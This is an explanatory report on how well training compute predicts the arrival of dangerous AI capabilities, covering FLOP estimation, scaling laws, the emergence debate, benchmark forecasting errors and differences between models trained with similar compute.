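# Training compute as a predictor of when dangerous AI capability arrives

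## What is training compute, and what would it mean for it to predict a dangerous capability?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that the training compute of notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. The models became far more capable over the same years. A developer can calculate training compute before training begins, so researchers and lawmakers hope it can warn of dangerous abilities, such as serious help with making a biological weapon or with breaking into computer systems. If a given amount of compute reliably brought a given ability, the plan for a training run would reveal that ability months before anyone could test for it. Some laws already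 attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

### Counting the operations

The usual unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one A100 performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week.

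There are two main ways to estimate the total for a model. The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of a chip × running time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Epoch AI is a research organisation that keeps the largest public database of AI models, and its methods page, *Estimation*, puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30 to 50 per cent. The page's worked example is ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. The developer reported about 2,500 days of chip time on Nvidia's V100, which has a peak speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Assuming 30 per cent utilisation, Epoch AI estimates the training compute as 2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 0.3, or 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

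The other method starts from the model itself. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

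training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same figure as in Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models*. A more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues, which accounts for the length of the training texts, gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only the active parameters.

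Each method can be used to check the other. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent, that cluster would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues describe as usual for the largest runs. In their review, the two methods typically agree to within a factor of two.

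### How large present training runs are

Most developers of leading models don't publish enough information to use either formula, so outsiders have to guess at the missing terms. Epoch AI therefore labels its estimates by how confident it is in them. There should be a 90 per cent probability that the true value lies within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, 10 of a "likely" one and about 31 of a "speculative" one. The table gives some of its estimates.

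| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Second-hand reports of chips and training time |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Parameters and tokens, which Meta published |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Size of the chip cluster, training time, xAI's statements |
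| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Comparison with earlier and rival models |

Training Grok-3 took about 22 times as much compute as training GPT-4, and it came out 23 months later, so compute grew about five-fold per year between them. The GPT-4 figure is uncertain, with Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval running from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Epoch AI estimated GPT-4o's training compute from its benchmark scores, a method it uses when a developer discloses almost nothing about a model. It fits a curve of benchmark scores against compute for models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that would match that model's scores. In a test on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is respectable for a rough estimate. But using such a figure to show that compute predicts capability is circular, because the figure already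 assumes that relationship. Epoch AI advises leaving these figures out of any such analysis.

For the closed frontier models of 2026, no public estimate of even this quality seems to exist. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026), an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, looked for reliable figures on recent models and found none. It quotes AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Mythos took around 10²⁷ FLOP, and notes that this would put the model roughly on the longer trend. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, used the hardware formula to reach a similar number. Chips performing 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second for three months at 40 per cent utilisation would give 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Both guesses start from the chips Anthropic probably had, and neither uses knowledge of the actual run, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

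### Stages of training, and effective compute

Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text and other data. Post-training covers all later changes the developer makes to the parameters, including fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for, say, solving mathematical problems correctly. Training compute does not include the extra computation a user can use on a task after training, by letting the model reason at length before it answers or by running it many times and keeping the best result.

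Pre-training has usually taken most of the training compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning took about 1 per cent of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B, while post-training took about 20 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Experts disagree on whether to count post-training. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because the known formulas relating compute to performance describe that stage and because developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly contributes to the final model's parameters, since nobody knows how the balance between the stages will shift. So far the choice has little effect on the total, because 20 per cent is small compared with an uncertainty of a factor of three. It matters more for interpreting the total, since a small amount of post-training can greatly change a particular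 skill.

Raw compute also ignores improvements in method. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations, and effective compute is an attempt to put models from different years on one scale:

effective compute = training compute × A

A, the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date, is the compute that a given capability required at that date divided by the compute it requires now. If reaching some level took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the reference date and takes 10²⁵ now, then A is 4, and a new run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 4 × 10²⁶.

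Vladimir Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) illustrates the adjustment and how uncertain it can be. Nesov expects a leading model of 2028 to take about 15 times the raw compute of one from 2026. He doubles this to 30 for a design that activates a smaller share of the parameters for each token, then lowers it to perhaps 20 because the larger model would run short of fresh training data. The 15 is a projection about chips and money, while the rest is judgement about methods that nobody has yet tried at that size. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw compute but much harder to measure. This difficulty is serious for a warning, because a developer knows the planned FLOP before a run but can establish A only by comparing what finished models can do. A may also differ from one skill to another.

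### What counts as crossing a threshold

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which people judge a model dangerous. A biological threshold might be that the model can help someone with basic scientific training produce a known pathogen, when that person would fail with only textbooks and a search engine. A cyberattack threshold might be that the model can find an unknown flaw in well-defended software and build a working attack on it without an expert's guidance. Such judgments have already limited one model's release. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that it withheld the model from general release because of the large increase in its capabilities. It instead gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

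Both examples are still too vague to test. A forecast that readers debated under *My picture of the present in AI* illustrates the detail a testable version needs. It gave a 60 per cent chance that, within six months, the best AI would produce a strong and complete attack on one of the ten most important consumer software targets. The AI would have to do this fully autonomously, with a carefully built set of supporting tools and $1 million of computation per target. Changing the budget or the tools may change whether the same model meets these criteria, even though its training compute stays the same.

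The first model to reach a capability threshold counts as the first crossing, whether or not its developer releases the model. A prediction about released models can therefore come true some time after the threshold was first crossed.

### Why people look to compute for a warning

A developer can test for a capability only after building a model that might have it. Training compute can be estimated earlier, from the planned number of parameters and training tokens, which the developer has to settle before committing a large cluster of chips for months.

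Outsiders can also roughly check the figure. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and it can report this without seeing the customer's code or data. Because compute is expensive, there are fewer organisations to monitor. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, though that sum covers serving customers as well as training.

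These advantages make compute easy to measure but have no bearing on how well it predicts dangerous capability. Heim and Koessler favour compute as a first filter for regulators, but they call it "only a crude proxy for model capabilities and an even cruder proxy for risks".

### Four different predictions

People who say that training compute predicts capability may mean that it predicts how models available at the same time rank in ability, how capable a given model is, when a model will first cross a capability threshold, or whether the next model will cross it. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for another.

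Ranking models by capability is the least demanding kind of prediction. To test it, one would check whether models from the same few months fall in the same order by compute as by capability, using compute figures that were not derived from test scores. Erben and colleagues recommend compute for roughly this purpose, to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, and advise against using it to track fixed levels of capability over time. If better methods cut the compute needed for every ability to a third within a year, and all developers adopt them, the ranking stays the same, but 10²⁶ FLOP now produces the capability that used to require 3 × 10²⁶.

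A claim about level needs a curve that holds for models outside the sample used to fit it, including models from other developers. Epoch AI reports that compute can predict benchmark scores when a developer scales up a single family of models. When the data, design or training differ, the scores are less predictable but still correlate with compute. Erben and colleagues find that compute correlates weakly with performance averaged over many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on an individual task. A dangerous capability such as building a working cyberattack is much closer to an individual task than to an average, so compute might not predict it even if it predicted a general score well.

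For a date, one needs the level and also the speed of approach. Let T be the effective compute at which the capability first appears, E the largest effective compute of any model today, and g the factor by which that maximum grows each year. Then:

years until the first crossing = log(T / E) / log(g)

If g were 4.5, in line with the growth in raw compute alone, a tenfold error in T would move the predicted date by about a year and a half. Faster growth makes the error in years smaller, but also leaves less time to act. The formula also assumes that developers keep to the trend, but they may pause or change course. The right evidence for the formula's accuracy is a record of dated forecasts, published in advance and scored afterwards.

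The claim about the next model is the hardest to support, because it requires knowing T more precisely than the gap between the current model and its successor. A forecast that some model will cross T in 2027 may be correct and still be of little use to a company that must decide in March whether its next run needs extra security. Supporting the claim would take warnings about particular models, issued before training, and a count of the false alarms and the crossings nobody flagged. When OpenAI proposed prediction error as a shared yardstick in November 2026, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on its scale, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The objection applies equally to a scale in FLOP, because someone still has to predict where dangerous capabilities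 will appear on it before a model reaches those points.

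## Why does more training compute usually produce a more capable model?

Developers can use extra compute to train a larger model, to train on more text, or both. In each case the model gets better at predicting text it has not seen, by an amount that researchers can forecast quite well. Better prediction usually improves performance on the tasks people care about, but that improvement is much harder to forecast. Warning of a dangerous capability depends on forecasting task performance.

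### From compute to loss

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. A perfect predictor of perfectly predictable text would have a loss of 0. A loss of 1.92 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 15 per cent (e^−1.92).

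Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how loss falls with scale. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. When neither model size nor data held training back, the loss followed a power law:

loss = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss follows the formula (C₀/C)^0.05, where C is the training compute and C₀ is a fitted constant. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and changing the ratio of the model's width to its depth forty-fold had little effect on the loss. They also noted that the trend must flatten eventually, since the formula would otherwise take the loss to zero.

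Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to divide a compute budget held up less well. Given ten times the compute, they recommended making the model about 5.5 times larger but training it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which makes adjustments to the parameters smaller as training goes on. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, which made short runs perform worse than they could have.

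Researchers call the new formula the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test it:

L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Even an ideal predictor would have a loss of E, because what a person will write next is not fully predictable. The term with N is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the term with D is the extra loss from its limited training data.

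At 20 tokens per parameter, training compute is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N². The formula then gives these values:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Cost of limited size | Cost of limited data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 0.076 | 0.151 | 1.92 |
| 10²⁵ | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 0.052 | 0.110 | 1.85 |

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 3.5 per cent and raises the typical probability of the right token from 14.7 to 15.7 per cent. No amount of training can remove 1.69 of the loss, but the part that training can remove falls by 29 per cent.

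These values are less exact than they look. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that the constants fitted them badly. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the constants too far, and their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected constants give a loss of 1.96 at 10²⁴ FLOP and 1.91 at 10²⁵. At 10²⁵, the two fits differ by nearly as much as a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss. At 10²⁶, the original formula gives 1.80, which is below the corrected estimate of the floor, 1.82 with a standard error of 0.03. Both fits also extrapolate far beyond the experiments. Even the largest model, trained on the largest amount of data, would have taken only about 5 × 10²² FLOP. The steady fall in loss is well established, but the exact loss at the scale of today's largest runs is uncertain.

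Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by comparing two DeepMind models trained with about the same compute. Gopher, the earlier model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0. The original formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. It also predicts that a run of 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a third of Gopher's compute, would have matched Gopher's loss with a good split between parameters and tokens. So even under the scaling law, the loss depends on how the developer divides the compute as well as on how much is used.

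### Why the curve is smooth, and what it assumes

The loss is an average over a huge number of predictions, which draw on spelling, grammar, facts, arithmetic and much else. A model might learn any one of these abruptly and still improve smoothly on average, because it learns different things at different times. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) describes a version of this idea called the quantization hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires knowledge in discrete units and that the number it can learn is proportional to its size. If it learns the most widely useful units first, later ones will lower the loss by less and less, which would explain the diminishing returns. This is still a hypothesis, and the constants in the scaling laws come from fitting curves to experiments, not from a theory of learning.

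The curve also holds only under the conditions in which researchers measured it. Hoffmann and colleagues never trained a model on the same text twice, so their formula does not cover a developer who runs short of new text and has to repeat it. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work finding that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower when the data is better. A change in training method can also shift the whole curve. In the Chinchilla experiments, a newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) reached a lower loss than the one used for Gopher.

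Developers may also depart from the compute-optimal curve on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, points out that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects many users may prefer a smaller model trained for longer, because it is cheaper to run. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 39 tokens per parameter.

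The loss depends on the test text and on how the developer splits text into tokens, so a loss of 1.9 at one company is not directly comparable with 1.9 at another. Any shared measure, such as the one OpenAI proposed in November 2026, has to account for these differences.

### From loss to abilities

Suppose one token in a thousand belongs to a specialised skill, such as writing a certain kind of program. If the model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 1, the probability it gives the right token rises from 5 per cent to 37 per cent, which could be enough to make its once useless code useful. Yet the average loss falls by only 0.002, a small fraction of the 0.07 that the formula gives for a tenfold increase in compute. It is impossible to tell from the average alone which skill has improved.

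A lower loss does not guarantee any improvement on a particular task. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite cases where scores level off while the loss keeps falling, and some benchmarks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected examples of abilities that seemed to arrive suddenly. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a typical chart, scores stay close to random guessing across a wide range of compute, then climb steeply. The table shows where some of these abilities first appeared.

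| Ability | Model | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- to 5-digit numbers | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering questions built around common misconceptions | Gopher, 280 billion parameters | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

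The word-meaning test shows how a forecast can fail. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded with roughly eight times the compute and no major change of design. Wei and colleagues warn against treating such figures as fixed requirements, because better data or methods may produce an ability at a smaller scale. The figures in their own examples also differ by model family. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 rose above chance at 2 × 10²² FLOP, while Google's LaMDA needed 10²³.

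### Are the jumps real?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and that p rises smoothly with scale. If the answer is L tokens long and earns credit only when every token is right, then:

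probability of full credit ≈ p^L

If a model has probability p of getting each token right, its chance of getting a long answer entirely right stays near zero over most of the range of p and then rises steeply. Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether this explains sudden gains in ability, using four models of the GPT-3 family on multiplication of 2-digit numbers and addition of 4-digit numbers. The models seemed to gain the ability suddenly when they were scored on whether the whole answer was right. When the researchers counted the wrong tokens in the same answers, the improvement was gradual. They then wrote many more test problems and found that even the smallest models did better than chance, but were right too rarely for a short test to show it.

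"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed on it appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires the output to match the target exactly, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model ranks the right option first. Rescoring LaMDA's multiple-choice answers by how much probability it had put on the right option made the sudden jumps in performance disappear.

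Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six tasks they analyzed, the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models that scored close to random. They did not think strict scoring was the full explanation, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, which have no chain of steps to get right. The multiple-choice result partly answers this objection, since a multiple-choice answer is also marked either right or wrong. But it does not change their other finding, that the improvement in loss did not let them predict the scale at which scores would rise sharply.

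*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, argues that some jumps in ability remain even with continuous scores. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a constructed example, a retrieval problem that a model can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers. This shows that a true jump is possible, but it is weak evidence about dangerous abilities, because nobody has shown that they depend on such a minimum. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly say that they do not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

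Much of the dispute is about whether jumps in capability are sharp and whether they are predictable. A sharp jump can still be predicted if someone has measured the smooth quantity underlying it and knows how that quantity relates to success. Warning of a jump depends on whether it can be predicted, however sharp it is.

### A dangerous task of twenty steps

Gradual scoring helps a forecaster, but all-or-nothing scoring is a fair measure of the harm from tasks where partial success may achieve nothing. An intruder who completes 19 of the 20 steps needed to take over a computer system may have gained nothing, and a procedure for making a pathogen may fail because of one mistake.

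If a task has 20 independent steps that must all succeed, and the model cannot repair a mistake, its chance of completing the task is its success rate per step raised to the twentieth power.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.2% |
| 0.85 | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 12.2% |
| 0.95 | 35.8% |
| 0.97 | 54.4% |

Reliability per step rises by about a fifth, but the model becomes 47 times as likely to complete the whole task. It goes from almost never succeeding to succeeding more often than not.

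A tester could easily miss the early part of this rise. If the model's success rate is 1.2 per cent, there is a 56 per cent chance that it solves none of 50 test problems. The tester could forecast the rise much better by scoring each step separately. Even then, a small error in the forecast for each step can produce a large error in the predicted success rate. If someone predicts a per-step reliability of 0.95 and the next model reaches 0.97, the predicted success rate is 36 per cent and the actual rate is 54 per cent.

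The faster reliability improves with compute, the more sudden the rise in success looks when plotted against compute. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute halves the error rate per step, starting from 0.20. Success on a task that requires 20 correct steps would then rise from 1 per cent to 12, 36 and 60 per cent over three such increases. That rise is steep, but there would be time to notice it if people tested models in between. Scaling laws for average loss don't give the true rate of improvement for a particular dangerous task.

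Real tasks also don't fully match the table's assumptions. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes will do better than these figures, while one that always fails at a single hard step will do worse, however reliable it is elsewhere. Repeated attempts can also raise the chance of success. If an attacker can easily try 100 times, and each attempt has an independent 1.2 per cent chance, the attacker has a 69 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Someone working with scarce laboratory materials has fewer chances to try again.

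### How well compute predicted benchmark scores

In Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), David Owen tested how much these difficulties worsen predictions in practice. He used 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. He estimated each model's loss by applying a scaling law to its parameter and token counts, then converted that loss into the compute that would produce it if divided well between parameters and tokens. This adjustment avoids overrating models like Gopher, whose compute was divided poorly. He then fitted a curve of benchmark scores against the adjusted compute.

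Forecasters commonly use an S-shaped curve for this last step. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues write it as:

accuracy = d + a / (1 + e^(−b(L₀ − L)))

Here d is the score of a model that is only guessing, a is the height of the rise, b is its steepness and L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway up. These a and b are unrelated to the exponents in the Chinchilla formula.

Owen (2024) tested the predictions by hiding the results of the more heavily trained models, fitting the curve to the rest and comparing its extrapolation with the hidden scores. For predictions across one order of magnitude of compute, the average error was 6 percentage points on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks. For individual BIG-Bench tasks, the average error was 18 points, which was still clearly better than chance. The error was under 10 per cent for more than half of these tasks but far larger for some,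 especially those with multiple-choice scoring.

An error of 6 points still allows a rough forecast of the next generation's overall capability, but an error of 18 points is a serious problem for a danger threshold. If the forecast for a particular task is 30 per cent, the true figure could be 12 or 48 per cent, which could call for quite different precautions. The overall forecast can also leave a wide range of dates. Epoch AI's extrapolation put human-level performance on BIG-Bench at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of adjusted compute, with a 90 per cent chance of reaching it by 5 × 10²⁶. The second figure is about eight times the first, a gap of about 17 months if compute grows 4.5-fold a year.

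Later work has mostly tried to improve the second half of the forecast. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that the standard power laws for loss cannot accurately model task performance, and they too predict scores in two steps. Owen's relation may also be weaker for newer models. Erben and colleagues (2025) report that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened as developers have turned to longer reasoning at the time of use and to training data written by other models. Outsiders cannot simply repeat Owen's test on the leading closed models of 2025 and 2026, because it requires their parameter and token counts.

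Even with better data on recent models, forecasts would have a further limit. Epoch AI found that when all the available models score close to guessing, their scores give little indication of where the steep part of the curve begins. A forecaster watching for the first model to cross a dangerous threshold may have only such scores. Scores on the separate steps of the task could provide the missing information, but only if someone has identified those steps and tested earlier models on them.

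## How much do models trained with similar compute differ in capability?

A model's general ability often differs from what its training compute would predict by about as much as a three- to five-fold change in compute would produce. On a single skill such as mathematics, the difference can be equivalent to more than a ten-fold change in compute. These estimates come mostly from models from 2023 and 2024, because more compute figures are available for them.

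### Scores and compute across many models

Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, plotted models' scores on two tests against Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and MATH Level 5 is the hardest part of a set of competition mathematics problems. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a score about 12 percentage points higher on GPQA Diamond. On MATH Level 5 the gain was about 17 points, but scores varied much more around the trend.

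Most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP scored little better than chance on GPQA Diamond, and some scored worse because they got the answer format wrong. Yi-1.5-34B scored 6 per cent, while guessing would score about 25 per cent.

The trends also leave out many of the best models, such as OpenAI's o1, whose compute nobody outside the company could estimate. The table that Epoch AI published with the result has GPQA Diamond scores for 48 models but compute figures for only 20 of them, and none of those 20 has one of the five highest scores. The table stops in October 2024 and lacks some later models that Denain discusses, but it has enough detail for the calculations below.

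A single test covers a narrow range of difficulty, so Epoch AI also combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index and relate capability to compute as follows:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

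Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of a model's methods. Across all the models with compute estimates, k was 0.22. GPT-5 is 0.84 above Claude 3.5 Sonnet in that paper's units, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points. A tenfold increase in compute adds 2.3 to its natural logarithm, so the slope is about 12 ECI points per tenfold increase.

### Compute and release date rise together

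That slope exaggerates the effect of compute. Later models usually have better methods as well as more compute, so the slope of a line fitted through models of all dates reflects the gains from both.

Ho and colleagues tried two ways around this. First, they compared models of different sizes within a single family, where the developer used the same methods and data throughout. Across three families of Meta's Llama models, the slope averaged about 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute and ranged from 7 to 11. Second, they fit compute and release date together, which implies a slope of about 7. They trust the second approach less because compute grew and methods improved so closely in step that their effects are hard to separate in the data.

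Training compute and release date can easily stand in for each other as predictors of capability. METR, a research organisation, measures AI progress by the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. It plotted this length against release date and found that it doubled about every seven months. The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* plotted it against training compute instead and found that it grew about five-fold for each tenfold increase. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, that implies a doubling every eight months. The two plots are about equally consistent with either compute or time as the cause.

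The next table compares only models of similar date or similar compute, drawn from the 20 models with both GPQA Diamond scores and compute estimates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score rose exactly linearly with the logarithm of compute, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

| Models compared | Number of models | Correlation between compute and score |
|---|---|---|
| All with a compute estimate | 20 | 0.62 |
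| Released in 2024 | 17 | 0.61 |
| At least 10²⁴ FLOP | 14 | 0.32 |
| Between 6 × 10²⁴ and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 7 | −0.28 |

Limiting the comparison to models from 2024 barely changes the correlation between compute and score, because those models still differed in compute by a factor of almost 90. The correlation disappears among models with similar compute. The seven models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP scored between 33 and 45 per cent, and GPT-4, which used the most compute, scored lowest. Seven models are too few to read anything into the negative correlation among them, but they show no benefit from more compute either. Other differences between models can easily hide the effect of such small differences in compute.

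Epoch AI warns of the same effect in correlations between benchmarks. METR's measurements cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models released that far apart rank in the same order on almost any test. A high correlation over such a long period gives little reason to trust the ranking of this year's models.

### Pairs of models

The five pairs of models below illustrate these differences. The first two pairs used nearly equal compute, and in the other three the model with far less compute did as well or better.

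| First model | Second model | Compute, first ÷ second | Measure | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (April 2024) | Qwen2.5 72B (September 2024) | 1.0 | MATH Level 5 | 22% and 58% |
| Gemma 2 27B (June 2024) | DeepSeek-V2.5 (September 2024) | 1.2 | MATH Level 5 | 23% and 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | DeepSeek-V2.5 (September 2024) | 21 | MATH Level 5 | 45% and 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 12 | ECI | 129.0 and 133.1 |
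| Falcon 180B (September 2023) | Llama 3 8B (April 2024) | 5 | ECI | 111.7 and 116.3 |

Llama 3 70B, from Meta, and Qwen2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, are about the same size and used almost exactly the same training compute. Their scores on MATH Level 5 differ by 36 points. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 17 points, that gap is equivalent to about a hundredfold increase. Their scores on the ECI, which measures general capability, differ by only 6.5 points, equivalent to about a fivefold increase at the rate within the Llama families. Someone who knew only the ECI scores would have badly underestimated the difference in mathematics.

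DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and scored higher on the ECI with less than a tenth of the compute. However, Epoch AI's 90 per cent intervals for the two scores overlap, at 124.7 to 130.8 for the Llama model and 128.6 to 135.6 for DeepSeek-V3. There is good evidence that DeepSeek-V3 was at least as capable, but weaker evidence that it was clearly better.

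The Falcon case is older and well known in policy debates. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which draws on an essay by Sara Hooker, then head of the company's research lab, lists Llama 3 8B among several small models that outperformed Falcon 180B. Falcon has over 22 times as many parameters, but it was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on about 15 trillion, so Falcon used only about five times as much compute. The same list includes Gemma 2 27B, which used more than half as much compute as Falcon. Such examples are good evidence against judging models by their size, but weaker evidence against judging them by compute. Cohere develops AI models, so it has an interest in how regulators choose which models to scrutinise.

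### Where the differences come from

Some of the difference in these pairs comes from the time between the two models. Ho and colleagues found that, among models with about the same compute, capability rose by a median of 0.4 units a year, or nearly 10 ECI points, though their estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units. A gap of a few months can therefore account for a good part of a pair's difference.

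Data quality also matters. Cohere cites research in which developers improved a model without using more compute, by removing duplicate or poor text from its training data, but it doesn't say how large the benefit was. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment, gives rough figures for some other choices of method. It credits Muon, a newer optimiser, with about the same benefit as doubling the compute. It also compares three model families on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short descriptions, and finds differences equivalent to using more than ten times the compute. The families include Gopher, from 2021, and Cerebras-GPT, from 2023, so this figure again mixes choice of method with progress over time.

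DeepSeek's results can't be fully explained by its type of architecture, a popular explanation, in which a model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. DBRX, an American model from March 2024, had the same general design and used 2.6 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V2, which came out six weeks later. Yet DBRX scored 30 per cent on GPQA Diamond, while DeepSeek-V2 scored 42 per cent. Such differences in developers' skill are hard to measure separately because outsiders see only the finished model.

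Post-training adds further variation. Meta released Llama 3.1 70B three months after Llama 3 70B, with the same number of parameters and, in Epoch AI's table, the same compute. The newer model scored 39 per cent on MATH Level 5, compared with 22 per cent for the older one.

Failed runs are the hardest source of variation to assess because developers seldom publish them. A company that gets a disappointing model may retrain it or never release it, so samples of released models probably make training look more reliable than it is.

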